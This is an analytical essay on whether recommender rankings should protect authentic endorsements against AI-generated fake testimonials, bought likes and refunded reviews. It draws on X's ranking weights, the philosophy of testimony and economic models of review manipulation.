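# Should AI Recommenders Protect Authentic Endorsements?

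## What an authentic endorsement is and how ranking systems use it

Recommender systems choose and order much of what people see online, such as posts in social media feeds, products on shopping sites and hotels on travel sites. They rely heavily on endorsements, which are any signs that a person values a product, a post or another person, including reviews, star ratings, likes, shares and testimonials. Sellers have long bought and invented endorsements, but until recently someone had to spend time writing or acting out a convincing fake. Generative AI has removed most of that work. People now disagree about whether ranking systems should protect authentic endorsements or ignore authenticity and look only at the results of their recommendations.

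A TikTok account called WellWithHer is a recent example of the kind that takes little effort to produce. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in the Futurism article *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* that the account posts AI-generated pictures of weeping women, each with a family story about GLP-1 drugs, the weight-loss injections that include semaglutide and tirzepatide. In one post, a woman cries in bed. She explains in the caption that she hid her injections from her sister for six months, and the next picture shows her sister's long, forgiving message on a phone screen, with a reminder below it from an app called Enzo that it is time for the next dose. Another woman cries in her office cubicle over a text from her daughter Emma, who has found the medicine in the fridge and wants her mother to appear in the family photos.

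Neither woman exists, so no sister or Emma wrote to them. The app may still be a good dose tracker, and a viewer who installs it and likes it has arguably lost nothing. But she may have installed it because of a family scene that never happened.

### Four conditions and six cases

An authentic endorsement comes from a real person, reports an experience that person had, gives that person's own opinion, and does not hide any payment, including refunds, free products and commissions. A paid endorsement can therefore be authentic. The National Advertising Division (NAD), which the US advertising industry founded in 1971 to regulate itself, takes a similar position on influencers. Ugurlayan's *Lessons from NAD on Influencer Marketing and Consumer Trust* states that paying influencers is not a problem on its face but can become one when consumers cannot readily tell an ordinary post from an advertisement.

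An endorsement can meet some of these conditions and fail others, as six common cases show.

| Case | Real person | Real experience | Own opinion | No hidden payment | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest review polished by AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosed paid post | Yes | If the creator used the product | If the creator was free to criticize | Yes | Usually not |
| Secretly refunded purchase | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No | Usually not |
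| Labelled virtual influencer | No | No | No | If the post discloses the brand deal | Yes |
| Unlabelled synthetic customer | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bought like | Sometimes | Rarely | No | No | Not necessarily |

A review polished by software is still an authentic endorsement as long as the software changes only the wording. If a buyer types "good blender, bit loud" and the program returns a paragraph about months of morning smoothies, the review no longer describes her own experience. It then fails the second condition, even though she is a real buyer who likes her blender.

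US brands mostly know that influencers must disclose their ties to a company, as *Creator Earns Commission on TikTok*, from the law blog TMCA, points out. But the disclosure on a paid post shows only that the creator was paid, and she can write "#ad" above a script about a cream she has never opened.

In a secretly refunded purchase, a seller refunds a buyer in exchange for a review and asks the buyer not to mention it. The buyer is real, the product arrived, and the praise may even be sincere. Readers cannot tell whether it is, because the seller has hidden the refund, which would lead them to discount the review.

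The conditions for an authentic endorsement are hard to apply to a bought like because it has so little content. The like may come from an automated account or from a real person paid to tap. Either way, it appears to show a preference that nobody formed.

The virtual influencer is the hardest of the six to classify. *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) describes how an agency or a single operator gives such a character a name, age, city and backstory, generates its pictures with AI, and sells brand deals on its behalf. Instagram asks operators to switch on an "AI-generated profile" setting, and TikTok asks for a label on realistic AI-generated posts. A labelled character need not deceive anyone about what it is, but it still cannot give an authentic endorsement, because it is not a person who could have had the experience.

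NAD holds the same view. MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) quotes a NAD vice president as saying that an avatar "by its very nature cannot have used a product." In *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* (2026), NAD attorney Laura Protzmann writes that a synthetic performer may not claim that its statements rest on actual experience, and that adding the words "AI-generated" does not fix such a claim. Her example is a virtual influencer that says "I am human" beside a label that states otherwise.

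The people behind the avatar could have tried the product, but then they are free to recommend it under their own names. If they present their experience as an invented woman's, readers attribute it to somebody who never had it. The condition about opinion is also open to objection, since human spokespeople often repeat what a company tells them to say. CommPRO's *How AI Stealth Influencers Are Becoming Health Influencers*, an opinion piece, grants this but notes that a human can turn a product down, whereas an avatar promotes whatever its creators choose. That difference matters, though perhaps not much for a human spokesperson who never refuses a fee.

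The table's last column, on AI use, does not line up with the others. AI had a part in both the polished review, which is authentic, and the synthetic customer, which is not. The refunded purchase and the bought like are inauthentic even when no AI is involved. Authenticity depends on how an endorsement relates to a person, an experience, an opinion and a payment, rather than on how it was produced. A platform that demoted every AI-written review would therefore demote a buyer who wanted help with her grammar and miss a refunded five-star review typed by hand. Authenticity is also harder to observe than AI use. Software can examine a text for traces of a language model, but the text alone rarely shows whether its author owns the product.

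### The ranking score

A ranking system usually orders items by a single number, the ranking score. For each item the system predicts how likely the user is to take various actions, multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

S(i) = Σₖ wₖ × P(user takes action k on item i)

Here i is the item, k runs over the actions, and wₖ is the weight of action k. The actions might be liking, replying, sharing and reporting on a social network, or clicking and buying on a shopping site. Actions the company wants more of get positive weights, and actions that show annoyance get negative ones.

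X (formerly Twitter) publishes much of its ranking code, so its score is a convenient example. X (2026) gives this same formula in the description accompanying the code and lists fifteen predicted actions, including likes, reposts, blocks and reports. In August 2026, the company released more of the system, including the model configuration (Slashdot, *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the newer code, puts the weight of a like at 0.5, a reply at 5, copying the link at 20 and a report at −234.

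Suppose two posts about the same app compete for a place in someone's feed. One is a plain review by a real user. The other is a synthetic testimonial, a first-person recommendation made with AI and attributed to a woman who does not exist. The weights below come from X, but the probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Plain review: probability | Contribution | Synthetic testimonial: probability | Contribution |
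|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.0200 | 0.10 | 0.0500 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.02 | 0.1000 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.0200 | 0.004 | 0.0800 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.0234 | 0.0004 | −0.0936 |
| Score | | | 0.0416 | | 0.1364 |

The synthetic testimonial scores more than three times as high as the review, although the viewer is four times as likely to report it. X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts that the viewer does not follow by 0.75. If she follows the reviewer but not the other account, this discount lowers the testimonial's score to 0.1023, which is still higher than the review's.

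The sum has no term for authenticity, which affects the score only if it changes the system's predictions of what viewers will do. If viewers realized the weeping woman was fake and reported her, the negative term would grow. The two posts would score the same at a report probability of about 0.0008, twice the figure in the table. Reports lower a fake's score less when it is more convincing, and not at all when nobody recognizes it.

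These weights change between releases. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a developer's reading of successive releases, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by December 2026, and the weight of "not interested" had moved from −43.2 in August to −55.72. Outsiders also have limited means of checking what X runs. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the company's 2025 release backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 points where the live system depended on models, services, lists or settings missing from the release. They add that outsiders cannot confirm that the code a company discloses is the code it uses. The form of the score is better established than any single weight. Twitter's 2023 release already used the same form, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reuses the weights from that period (13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet,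 0.5 for a like) in a model where the total determines how widely a post circulates.

A company can also write exceptions into the sum. Mick reports that X now labels posts that solicit replies and that, by X's own description, predicted replies to those posts no longer count towards their scores. He cannot confirm that the rule is active because one switch for it is outside the public code. The rule would not affect a post from an invented customer who didn't ask for a reaction.

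### Where endorsements enter

Ranking systems can use endorsements to calculate scores, rank the endorsements themselves as content, or give them to an AI model to read as text. A fake endorsement has a different effect in each case.

Endorsements are part of the input from which the system makes its predictions. X's ranking model uses each viewer's engagement history, which includes what that viewer has liked, shared and replied to. A bought like enters the system as input, and it affects a post's score less directly than its buyer may hope. A thousand bought likes do not add 500 points to a post, because the weight of 0.5 multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will like the post, not the number of likes it already has. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* makes the same point about reports, against a popular belief that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Coordinated reports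 could still affect the model's training or other systems outside the formula, and the same presumably goes for bought likes. X also lists engagement counts among the data that it attaches to candidate posts. Where a shopping site uses the average star rating as an input, bought five-star reviews affect ranking more directly, because they raise the average, which helps to move the product up.

In other cases, such as the WellWithHer posts, the system ranks the endorsement itself. The women in these posts are fake, but if real viewers stop to look, their reactions are genuine and nobody needs to buy likes. Viewing time matters for such posts. The code Twitter released in 2023 appeared not to predict whether a user would linger on a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the omission, arguing that ranking by such involuntary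 signals amplifies trashy content that people cannot help staring at. X now predicts viewing time, with a weight of 0.004 per second. Taken at face value, ten extra seconds in front of a crying face would add 0.04, almost as much as the whole score of the plain review in the example. The real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions.

AI models also read endorsements. A shopper who asks an AI assistant for a quiet blender may get one paragraph based on hundreds of reviews that she never opens. If some of them are fabricated, she can't notice the odd phrasing or the suspicious cluster of dates, so the assistant has to judge the reviews for her. Social feeds are moving in this direction too. Bekavac and Mayer describe how X began using its language model, Grok, in moderation, annotation and ranking in 2025, while keeping the model's instructions and inner workings hidden.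 They also quote Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta is merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook and Instagram. A model that reads posts could in principle look for signs of a false testimonial, but it could also look for the wrong thing. Mick notes that X's automatic labels for spam replies include one called "llm slop". Judging by its name, the label concerns how someone wrote the text, so X might apply it to an honest recommendation polished with AI but not to a false one written by hand.

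### Three positions

People who accept all of this can still disagree about what a ranking system should do. One position is that it should protect authentic endorsements for their own sake, and so demote fabricated ones, showing them to fewer people than it otherwise would, even where the recommendation turns out well. Another is that it should protect authenticity only where doing so produces better recommendations. A third is that it should give no separate weight to whether an endorsement is genuine, and should optimize for other results, such as purchases that buyers keep or satisfaction that they report later.

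People who hold these positions would treat a false testimonial for a good product differently. Suppose the weeping woman leads ten thousand people to an app and nearly all of them are glad to have it. Someone who values authenticity for its own sake would demote the post anyway. Someone who values it as a means would first want to know whether leaving the post up makes future recommendations worse, for instance because viewers stop believing real customers. Someone who would ignore authenticity would leave the post where it is because nearly all the users are satisfied.

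## Reasons to protect authenticity in ranking and reasons to ignore it

Two arguments support protecting authenticity, one about evidence and one about deception, and a third supports ignoring it.

### Endorsements as evidence

The argument for protecting authenticity as a means to better recommendations has three premises:

1. An endorsement is evidence about a product because giving one is easy for somebody who has used the product and costly, or impossible, for somebody who has not.
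2. If fabrication becomes cheap and ranking systems treat fakes like any other endorsement, poor products will collect as much praise as good ones.
3. Praise that poor and good products collect equally is no evidence of quality, either for readers or for ranking systems.

Conclusion: a system that aims at good recommendations should demote fabricated endorsements.

Fake reviews can weaken the evidence that a review provides. Suppose half of all blenders are quiet, and 80% of buyers of quiet blenders call them quiet, as do 20% of buyers of loud ones. A shopper who reads one random review calling a blender quiet should raise her estimate of the chance that it is quiet from 50% to 80%. Now suppose sellers fabricate half of every blender's reviews, and the fakes always call it quiet. A random review then calls a quiet blender quiet 90% of the time and a loud one quiet 60% of the time, so her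 estimate should rise only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. The result depends on which sellers post fakes.

| Who posts fakes | Her estimate if half of those blenders' reviews are fake | Her estimate if nine in ten are fake |
|---|---|---|
| All sellers | 60% | 52% |
| Only sellers of loud blenders | 57% | 47% |
| Only sellers of quiet blenders | 82% | 83% |

If only the sellers of loud blenders buy fake reviews, and they buy many, praise for quietness becomes weak evidence that a blender is loud, whereas fakes bought only by sellers of quiet blenders make praise slightly more informative than honest reviews alone would. The second premise is therefore partly a claim about who buys fake reviews, which researchers can test with market data.

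These estimates also assume that the shopper knows how common fakes are. If she doesn't, she may go on believing 80% when she should believe 60%, or become so suspicious that she ignores honest reviews as well. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) call these the misinformation effect and the mistrust effect, separate the two, and point out that either can also benefit consumers.

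*The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on how authenticity affects the ranking systems themselves. Recommenders trained on human reviews outperformed those trained on AI-generated ones, even when tested on AI-generated reviews. But the AI reviews were either people's own reviews refined with AI or texts that a platform generated from product data, so the result concerns how the text was produced and offers little evidence about sellers who invent customers. Recommenders also performed better with either kind of AI review than with no review text.

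A critic can object that even honest reviews are poor evidence. *Reputation Failure*, a 2019 law article by Arbel, describes reviews as a public good, because the writer does the work and strangers get the benefit, so few people write them. Those who do have often had a very good or very bad experience, and some misstate what happened. Arbel cites research that found an average correlation of only 0.18 between users' ratings and the scores of *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products. About a third of the correlations were negative.

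That figure is sobering, though buyers and testers may care about different things. More importantly, a ranking system can correct for honest reviewers' habits, such as staying silent after middling experiences, because these reviewers, unlike sellers who fabricate reviews, don't change their behavior to defeat the correction. Arbel doesn't give up on reviews either, and wants the law to improve the flow of reliable ones. If honest reviewers are already unpaid, a ranking that places fake reviews above theirs will probably discourage them further.

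Readers can partly protect themselves by reading both the one-star and the five-star reviews, as a researcher advises in Temple University's *Can online reviews be trusted?* (2026). This helps against one-sided praise, but it does not show a shopper which five-star reviews to disregard, and she cannot do it if she reads only an AI assistant's summary.

### Testimonials as a person's word

The argument for protecting authenticity in its own right starts from what people do when they recommend something:

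1. A person who gives a testimonial asks others to take her word, and so becomes answerable to them for it.
2. A fabricated testimonial invites the same trust although nobody had the experience, so it deceives those who believe it, even if the product is good.
3. A platform that knowingly shows a deceptive message to more people shares responsibility for the deception.

Conclusion: a platform has a reason to demote fabricated testimonials that does not depend on how the product turns out.

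The first premise comes from the philosophy of testimony, which studies how people learn from what others tell them. Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) distinguishes telling someone something from merely asserting it in his presence. If a woman tells a man that it is noon and he gives her word no weight, he slights her, but if he only overhears her telling someone else, he can ignore it without slighting anyone. Hinchman explains this by treating telling as an invitation to trust, which also lets the person she told hold her to account if she cannot back up what she said. Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* similarly separates believing a speaker from believing a statement, and describes the speaker as taking responsibility for the statement's truth.

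Nobody takes that responsibility for the weeping woman's story. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (Brown, 2026) summarizes the view of the philosophers Butlin and Viebahn, who argue that an AI model could not take it on either. They argue that only a speaker whom others can sanction can assert anything, and that losing credibility is not bad for a language model, just as it is not bad for a faulty thermometer. The company behind the app does have credibility to lose, but it delivers its message through somebody who has none.

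Philosophers dispute whether a speaker's assurance adds anything to ordinary evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* presents a case from Jennifer Lackey in which a friend tells someone that the ice cream shop is open while Evelyn eavesdrops. Evelyn received no assurance, yet her belief seems as well justified as that of the person who did. Some defenders of the assurance view now add that the speaker must also be reliable. Lackey answers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, that it is then unclear what the assurance contributes. If she is right, testimonials are only evidence, and the second argument may reduce to the first.

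The argument need not fail, because its first premise concerns what speakers owe to the people they address. Evelyn may learn as much as the friend's listener, but if the shop turns out to be closed, only the listener can complain that the friend misled her. Someone who gives a public testimonial addresses everyone who sees it, so viewers are in the listener's position. The argument covers fewer endorsements than the argument from evidence. Someone who clicks "like" is hardly telling anyone anything, and most shoppers treat an average of 4.3 stars from 900 buyers as a statistic. The case against bought likes therefore has to rest mainly on the damage they do to evidence.

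### The satisfied user

A case from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that even a viewer who likes the app may have a complaint. Fred, who is normally reliable, tells Wilma that Barney has been at a conference all day. Fred made this up, but it happens to be true. Wilma believes him and has not been careless, yet she does not seem to know where Barney was.

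Fake praise for a good product is much like Fred's case, except that Fred had no idea where Barney was, while a seller who invents a customer may know from its own records that the app works. If so, the viewer's belief that the app works is not true just by luck. She is still wrong about who is recommending it and why, and a defender of the second argument has to explain why that matters when the app is good.

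One explanation comes from work on manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) argues that deception causes "process harm" (harm to how someone reaches a decision) because it always bypasses rational decision-making. "Always" seems too strong, since a viewer might notice the app because of the weeping woman and then compare its price and features with three others' before installing it.

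In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) summarizes a narrower account by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in which manipulation is hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities for the manipulator's ends. It interferes with their ability to make decisions they recognize as their own. Brown himself writes about the authenticity of users, not endorsers, and holds that a user is authentic partly insofar as she acts on desires she endorses on reflection. His idea can still serve as a test here. A woman who is ashamed of her injections installs the app because of a story about another woman's forgiving sister, then learns that the sister never existed. If she doesn't mind, her complaint is weak. If she feels used, she has a complaint even if she is satisfied with the dose reminders, and a survey about the app alone will not detect it.

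American courts have made it harder for a platform to reply that the seller did the deceiving and the platform only carried the post. Brown recounts that in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated platforms' decisions about how to display and order posts under their guidelines as expressive choices, though it left open whether recommendation algorithms also make such choices. A federal appeals court then held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech. West and colleagues object that recommendation systems merely predict what users will do. Brown doubts that this objection settles the question, since a company still chooses what to predict and why.

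Still, a platform can show a testimonial without vouching for it, just as a newspaper can print a reader's letter without vouching for its truth. The third premise is most plausible when the platform knows that a testimonial is fabricated or ignores strong signs that it is, and weak when a convincing fake has fooled everyone, including the platform.

### Ranking by results

The argument for ignoring authenticity needs no theory of testimony:

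1. People use recommendations to find things that will satisfy them.
2. Platforms can measure satisfaction directly, through surveys, returns and complaints.
3. Once a platform has these measurements, knowing whether an endorsement is authentic does not improve its predictions of satisfaction.

Conclusion: a ranking system should optimize for measured results and give authenticity no separate weight.

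The measurements have to be better than clicks and viewing time. Brown describes a user who stops at a video for twelve seconds, perhaps because he enjoys it, because he hates it, or because his spouse has started talking to him. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, recommend surveying users instead. A platform can survey only a small fraction of its users, but it can train a model on their answers to predict the other users' answers, and use those predictions as a ranking objective. Some companies already do this.

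One advantage of the method is that nobody needs to recognize a fake endorsement. If users regret installing a bad app, its predicted satisfaction falls, and the weeping woman's post falls in the ranking, however convincing she is. The method is weakest when a product is new, because there are no returns or survey answers yet. That is also when shoppers and ranking systems depend most on what early users say. A platform could show new products to a small test audience first, but those people would still be relying on the fake endorsements when they choose.

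Defenders of ranking by results can add that fake praise may work like advertising. A seller gains more from a first sale if the product is good enough to bring the customer back, so sellers of the best products may promote them most heavily, including with fake reviews. The bottom row of the blender table describes such a market, and economists have formally modeled when one could arise. But promotion signals quality only if it costs something, and AI has made fake reviews very cheap. Open advertising could also send the signal without deceiving anyone. Defenders may answer that shoppers skip advertisements and read reviews, so a good new blender never finds its first buyers. Even then, the seller could give some blenders away and ask the recipients to disclose the gift in their reviews.

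Dietary supplements are a harder test because they are what economists call credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after using them. Suppose a man takes a capsule every morning for a year to protect his heart. He feels well, as he probably would have anyway. He does not return the capsules or complain, and he reports in the survey that he is very satisfied. His answers would be the same if the capsules contained rice flour. A moving testimonial may even have raised his satisfaction by making him more confident in the capsules. The second premise holds here, since the platform can measure satisfaction, but satisfaction no longer shows whether he got what he paid for.

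This defeats ranking by results for such goods, unless feeling satisfied is all that matters, but it does not show that authentic reviews would do better. An honest buyer's review saying that the capsules protect her heart meets all four conditions of authenticity, but it is nearly worthless as evidence of that because she cannot know whether they do. She can report the taste, the delivery and perhaps an upset stomach, but a ranking system would need laboratory tests and clinical trials to judge the health claim. The evidence argument therefore gives little reason to protect her praise. The argument from taking a person's word still applies, because someone who invents a woman "saved" by the capsules also misleads readers about whether a real person is vouching for them.

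The WellWithHer posts involve both sorts of product. Users can judge a dose tracker within a week or two, but they are much less able to judge the long-term effects of the drugs that the posts also present sympathetically.

### Authenticity among the values of recommender design

Researchers who study how to build human values into recommenders have mostly used "authenticity" to mean something other than genuine endorsements. Stray and colleagues, who came from universities, the BBC and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify, compiled a list of 31 values from earlier lists, expert discussion and a small survey. The list includes "self-expression, authenticity", which means that a platform should help users express their identity and decide how to present it to others. They suggest a measure related to the amount and quality of content users create, and their examples of helpful design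 include Snapchat filters. A platform could do well by that standard even if every testimonial its users read were invented.

Three other values on the list are more relevant to the dispute. Usefulness, which the list links to long-term retention and satisfaction surveys, suits people who want to rank by results. Agency includes a rule that platforms should not manipulate users for the benefit of other stakeholders, which fits the complaint about the invented sister. Accuracy means that systems should not spread untrustworthy information. This would apply to a false claim about a drug, and arguably to a false claim about who is speaking.

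Stray and colleagues' list of values omits genuine endorsements, but this is no argument against protecting them, because the list is neither ranked nor presented as complete. They observe that values such as privacy and transparency seem to matter largely because they contribute to more basic ones, including autonomy. Authentic endorsement could matter for the same reason. Designers also know how to include a related concern in a ranking score. A simplified formula that Brown reproduces rewards likes, comments and shares, and subtracts six times the probability that an account is fake. That penalty would miss a real account that posts a story from an invented customer.

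### What protection could cost honest speakers

Even someone who accepts both arguments for protection may doubt that platforms should act on them. A pseudonymous reviewer can be authentic, since the definition requires a real person, not a real name. But a platform cannot see her experience, and may ask for an identity document instead. A patient who would describe a drug's side effects under a username may not be willing to hand over that document. A shop can avoid the problem by checking that she bought the product and keeping her name private, but a social network where nobody bought anything has no purchase record to check.

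People who have a disability that makes typing difficult, or who write in a second language, are most at risk of having a platform demote their honest reviews because they used AI. McGraw Hill's *Fake online reviews become more common with AI* (2025), a textbook publisher's blog post, notes that some non-native English speakers use AI to check their wording, and that no clear test separates their genuine reviews from AI-written fakes.

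The obvious answer is to apply the same rule no matter how someone produced the words. Brown reports that Fisher, Howard and Kira recommend such technology-neutral moderation for harmful content. Fisher argues elsewhere that AI-generated content should carry a label and does not count as the user's own speech, unless the user adopts the text, for instance by pasting it into a post. Brown asks why posting a deepfake would not then count as adopting it too. For endorsements, the condition about experience decides whether adoption is enough, because a buyer can adopt a program's wording but not an experience she never had.

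The remaining objection is that judging authenticity gives a company power over whose praise and complaints people see. Brown argues that demoting speech, much like removing it, frustrates the speaker's interest in reaching an audience and so needs a justification, although nobody has a right to a large audience. He also discusses Chomanski and Lauwaert, who fear that governments with the power to require AI labels would scrutinize politically inconvenient messages the most. A shopping site has a similar temptation to examine praise for a rival's products more closely than praise for its own.

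A supporter of protection can reply that a ranking system always puts somebody lower, and that ignoring fakes pushes honest reviewers down. That is true, but the two harms may not be equal. Brown thinks it is easier to say that a platform wrongs a user when it deliberately demotes her than when it predicts that few people will engage with her post. If so, treating an authentic endorsement as fake (a false positive) should count for more than missing a fake. Someone who thinks a false positive is nine times as bad as a missed fake should want the platform to demote an endorsement only when it is more than 90% sure that it is fake. Stray and colleagues suggest that platforms be open about what they suppress and let people appeal when their content is removed. Both measures would also make biased enforcement easier to spot. The invented woman has no interest in being heard, and the company that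 made her can still advertise under its own name.

Data cannot settle whether a contented buyer has a complaint about an invented endorser, how much blame a platform shares, or how many honest speakers it may demote by mistake. Other disputed premises are empirical:

- Sellers of poor products fabricate at least as many endorsements as sellers of good ones.
- Honest reviews carry useful information about quality, and readers who suspect fakes discount those reviews too.
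- Satisfaction, returns and complaints track quality, and authenticity adds nothing to predictions that already use them.
- People who learn that a fabricated testimonial persuaded them object to it even when they like the product.
- Platforms can demote fabricated endorsements without also demoting many authentic ones, including those from pseudonymous reviewers and people who write with AI.

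## Economic models of fake endorsements and of the platform's choice

As the blender example showed, fakes can make praise more or less informative, depending on which sellers buy them. They also change how often a shopper judges products correctly. Suppose half of all products are good. A good product earns a top rating with probability 0.8, and a bad one still earns it with probability 0.3 because some buyers are easily pleased. A product with a top rating then has a 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73% chance of being good. The table shows what happens when sellers buy ratings.

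| Who buys ratings | Good products with a top rating | Bad products with a top rating | Chance that a top-rated product is good | Products she judges correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 30% | 73% | 75% |
| Only sellers of bad products | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Only sellers of good products | 100% | 30% | 77% | 85% |
| All sellers, until every product has one | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

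The last column applies to a shopper who believes that top-rated products are good and all others are bad. When only good sellers buy fake endorsements, she gains because she no longer passes over good products that happened to get bad early reviews.

Economists have tried to work out which row a market ends up in. They assign goals to sellers, readers and sometimes the platform, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that none of them would change given what the others do.

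### Which sellers buy more fakes

*Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (Dellarocas, 2006) models firms that pay to post anonymous praise of their own products. Consumers learn more from the forum than they would from honest opinions alone if better firms post more of this praise than worse firms do, and less if worse firms post more. Better firms post more when a firm's payoff, after the cost of posting, is supermodular in quality and manipulation, meaning that extra fake praise adds more to a better firm's payoff than to a worse firm's.

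Defenders of ranking by results appeal to repeat business, which can produce such a payoff. Suppose one fake review brings a hotel one new guest, and each stay earns it $50. Guests come back three times to the good hotel and never to the bad one, so a new guest is worth $200 to the good hotel and $50 to the bad one. If a fake review costs $100, only the good hotel buys one. If AI cuts the price to $1, both do, and travelers can no longer tell the hotels apart by their reviews.

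For fakes to inform people in a social media feed, then, sellers would have to depend on returning customers, and fakes would have to cost real money. An app that bills a year's subscription on the first day does not meet the first condition. Evidence that the products with the worst results in independent tests attract the most fakes would rule out the possibility that fakes inform people. Dellarocas also finds that where honest opinions are precise enough, all firms and society as a whole would usually be better off if nobody could manipulate the forum. Firms keep paying for manipulation because consumers expect it and would underrate a firm that abstained.

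In *Promotional Chat on the Internet*, Mayzlin (2006) models two firms that sell competing products at the same price and can buy fake praise for them. Informed customers post unpaid praise of the better product, and an undecided consumer reads one message at random. In this model, the firm with the weaker product buys more fake praise, because each additional message adds less to a firm's chances than the one before, and the better firm already has its customers' messages.

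Suppose customers post 10 messages for the better product, its maker adds 2, and the rival posts 7. The consumer reads a message for the better product with probability 12/19, or 63%. She should still follow the message she reads, although without promotion it would always have been right. This result requires many honest customers who speak up for good products. Where few do, the better firm has less reason to limit its own promotion. Mayzlin's explanation would also fail if the makers of products with plenty of genuine praise bought more fakes than the makers of inferior rivals. Researchers have since examined this question using market data.

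*Controlling Fake Reviews* (Yasui 2021) models sellers who get fake reviews by refunding buyers. The seller gets the purchase price back as revenue, minus the platform's fee, so it pays only that fee for each fake review, though finding willing reviewers takes increasing effort. A 15% fee is $3 on a $20 product and $7.50 on a $50 one. Products with better reputations sell at higher prices, so fake reviews become more expensive as a seller's rating improves, and sellers with poor ratings buy more of them. Among sellers with the same rating, however, those with better products buy more because they benefit more from a good reputation.

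Sophisticated readers, who understand all this, find ratings more informative with fakes than without. Credulous readers, who expect no fakes, overrate the products. Under reasonable assumptions, stricter filtering reduces the credulous readers' error, but it can also remove information that the sophisticated readers were using. Yasui also finds that a platform should give old reviews more weight than it would in a market without fakes, because sellers buy more fakes after their ratings fall, which makes ratings recover faster than they should.

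Yasui's model implies that raw data on real sellers can mislead. Poor products often have poor ratings, so the data can show sellers of poor products buying more fakes even if sellers of good products buy more at any given rating. A fair test would compare sellers with equal ratings, using a separate measure of product quality. If those with worse products bought more fakes, Yasui's case for lenient filtering would fail. That case is already doubtful for synthetic testimonials, because inventing a customer costs the same whether the product sells for $20 or $50.

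### What readers can still learn

Glazer, Herrera and Perry (2020), in *Fake Reviews*, asked whether readers can learn anything from a mixture of honest and fake reviews, setting aside the question of who buys. Each review is a number between 0 and 1. Honest reviewers report their experience. A fake reviewer, who knows nothing about the product, picks the number that will raise readers' opinion of it most. If he always picked 1, readers would ignore every 1. He therefore varies his reviews above some cutoff, favoring the higher numbers, so that all reviews above it are equally persuasive.

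In one of their examples, three reviews in four are honest, and a review score of 0.9 known to be honest would mean a 90% chance that the product is good. But any score above the cutoff of two thirds, even a perfect 1, raises a reader's estimate only from 50% to 67%. On average, a single review of a good product raises the estimate to 59%, compared with 67% if every review were honest. Readers still learn, but more slowly, at a rate that depends on the share of fakes. If nine reviews in ten were fake, the same formulas would cap the estimate after a single review at 51%.

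Glazer and colleagues also let the platform delete reviews or lump them together before readers see them, for example by removing the most extreme ones. This only makes readers worse off, because the platform throws away honest reviews along with the fakes and the fake reviewers adjust. The proof assumes that the platform knows nothing about a review except what it says. Real platforms have purchase records, account histories and payment details, so the result is a weak objection to filters that use them. It applies better to a feed or an AI assistant that discounts glowing praise based on the text alone. A platform could test the result by hiding extreme reviews from some shoppers, based only on the reviews' text, and checking whether those shoppers chose better products than others did.

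Readers in this model know how common fakes are. *Fake reviews and naive consumers* (Knapp, 2026) adds naive readers, who take every review at face value. Extreme praise persuades them but makes aware readers suspicious, so a fake reviewer has to balance the two effects. The more naive readers there are, the more positive the fakes become. If half of all reviews are fake and quality is evenly distributed from 0 to 1, the mildest fake under Knapp's formulas is at about 0.59 when almost no readers are naive and about 0.76 when half are.

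Warning people about fakes therefore helps those who remain naive, because the fakes become milder and mislead them less. It slightly hurts those who already knew about fakes, because milder ones are harder to distinguish from honest reviews. In Knapp's numerical examples, consumers as a whole generally gain.

Knapp then considers honest reviewers who want to help others and care about being believed. A guest who thinks her hotel deserves a 10 may give it an 8, because readers who are aware of fakes would discount a 10. Her readers choose better on balance, but she has misstated her opinion. Fakes can therefore make a real customer's review less authentic. A ranking system that averages the scores would also underrate the best hotels.

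The prediction about warnings is easy to check. If a shopping site displayed a prominent notice about fake reviews and the fakes remained as glowing as before, that would be strong evidence against Knapp's account of fake reviewers. The account may also fit social media feeds poorly, because his fake reviewers only have to persuade whoever reads them, whereas someone who posts in a feed first has to reach people. The need for likes and replies could cancel the pressure towards mild praise.

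### Rewards attached to the rating

When a ranking system favors highly rated products, sellers want a top rating both for better placement and for its effect on buyers. Nguyen (2026) separates these motives in *Suspicious Perfection*. Part of a seller's return depends on how credible buyers find the rating. The rest is a fixed reward for the rating itself, such as a badge or a better position on the page. Sellers still receive this reward when buyers distrust a crowded five-star category.

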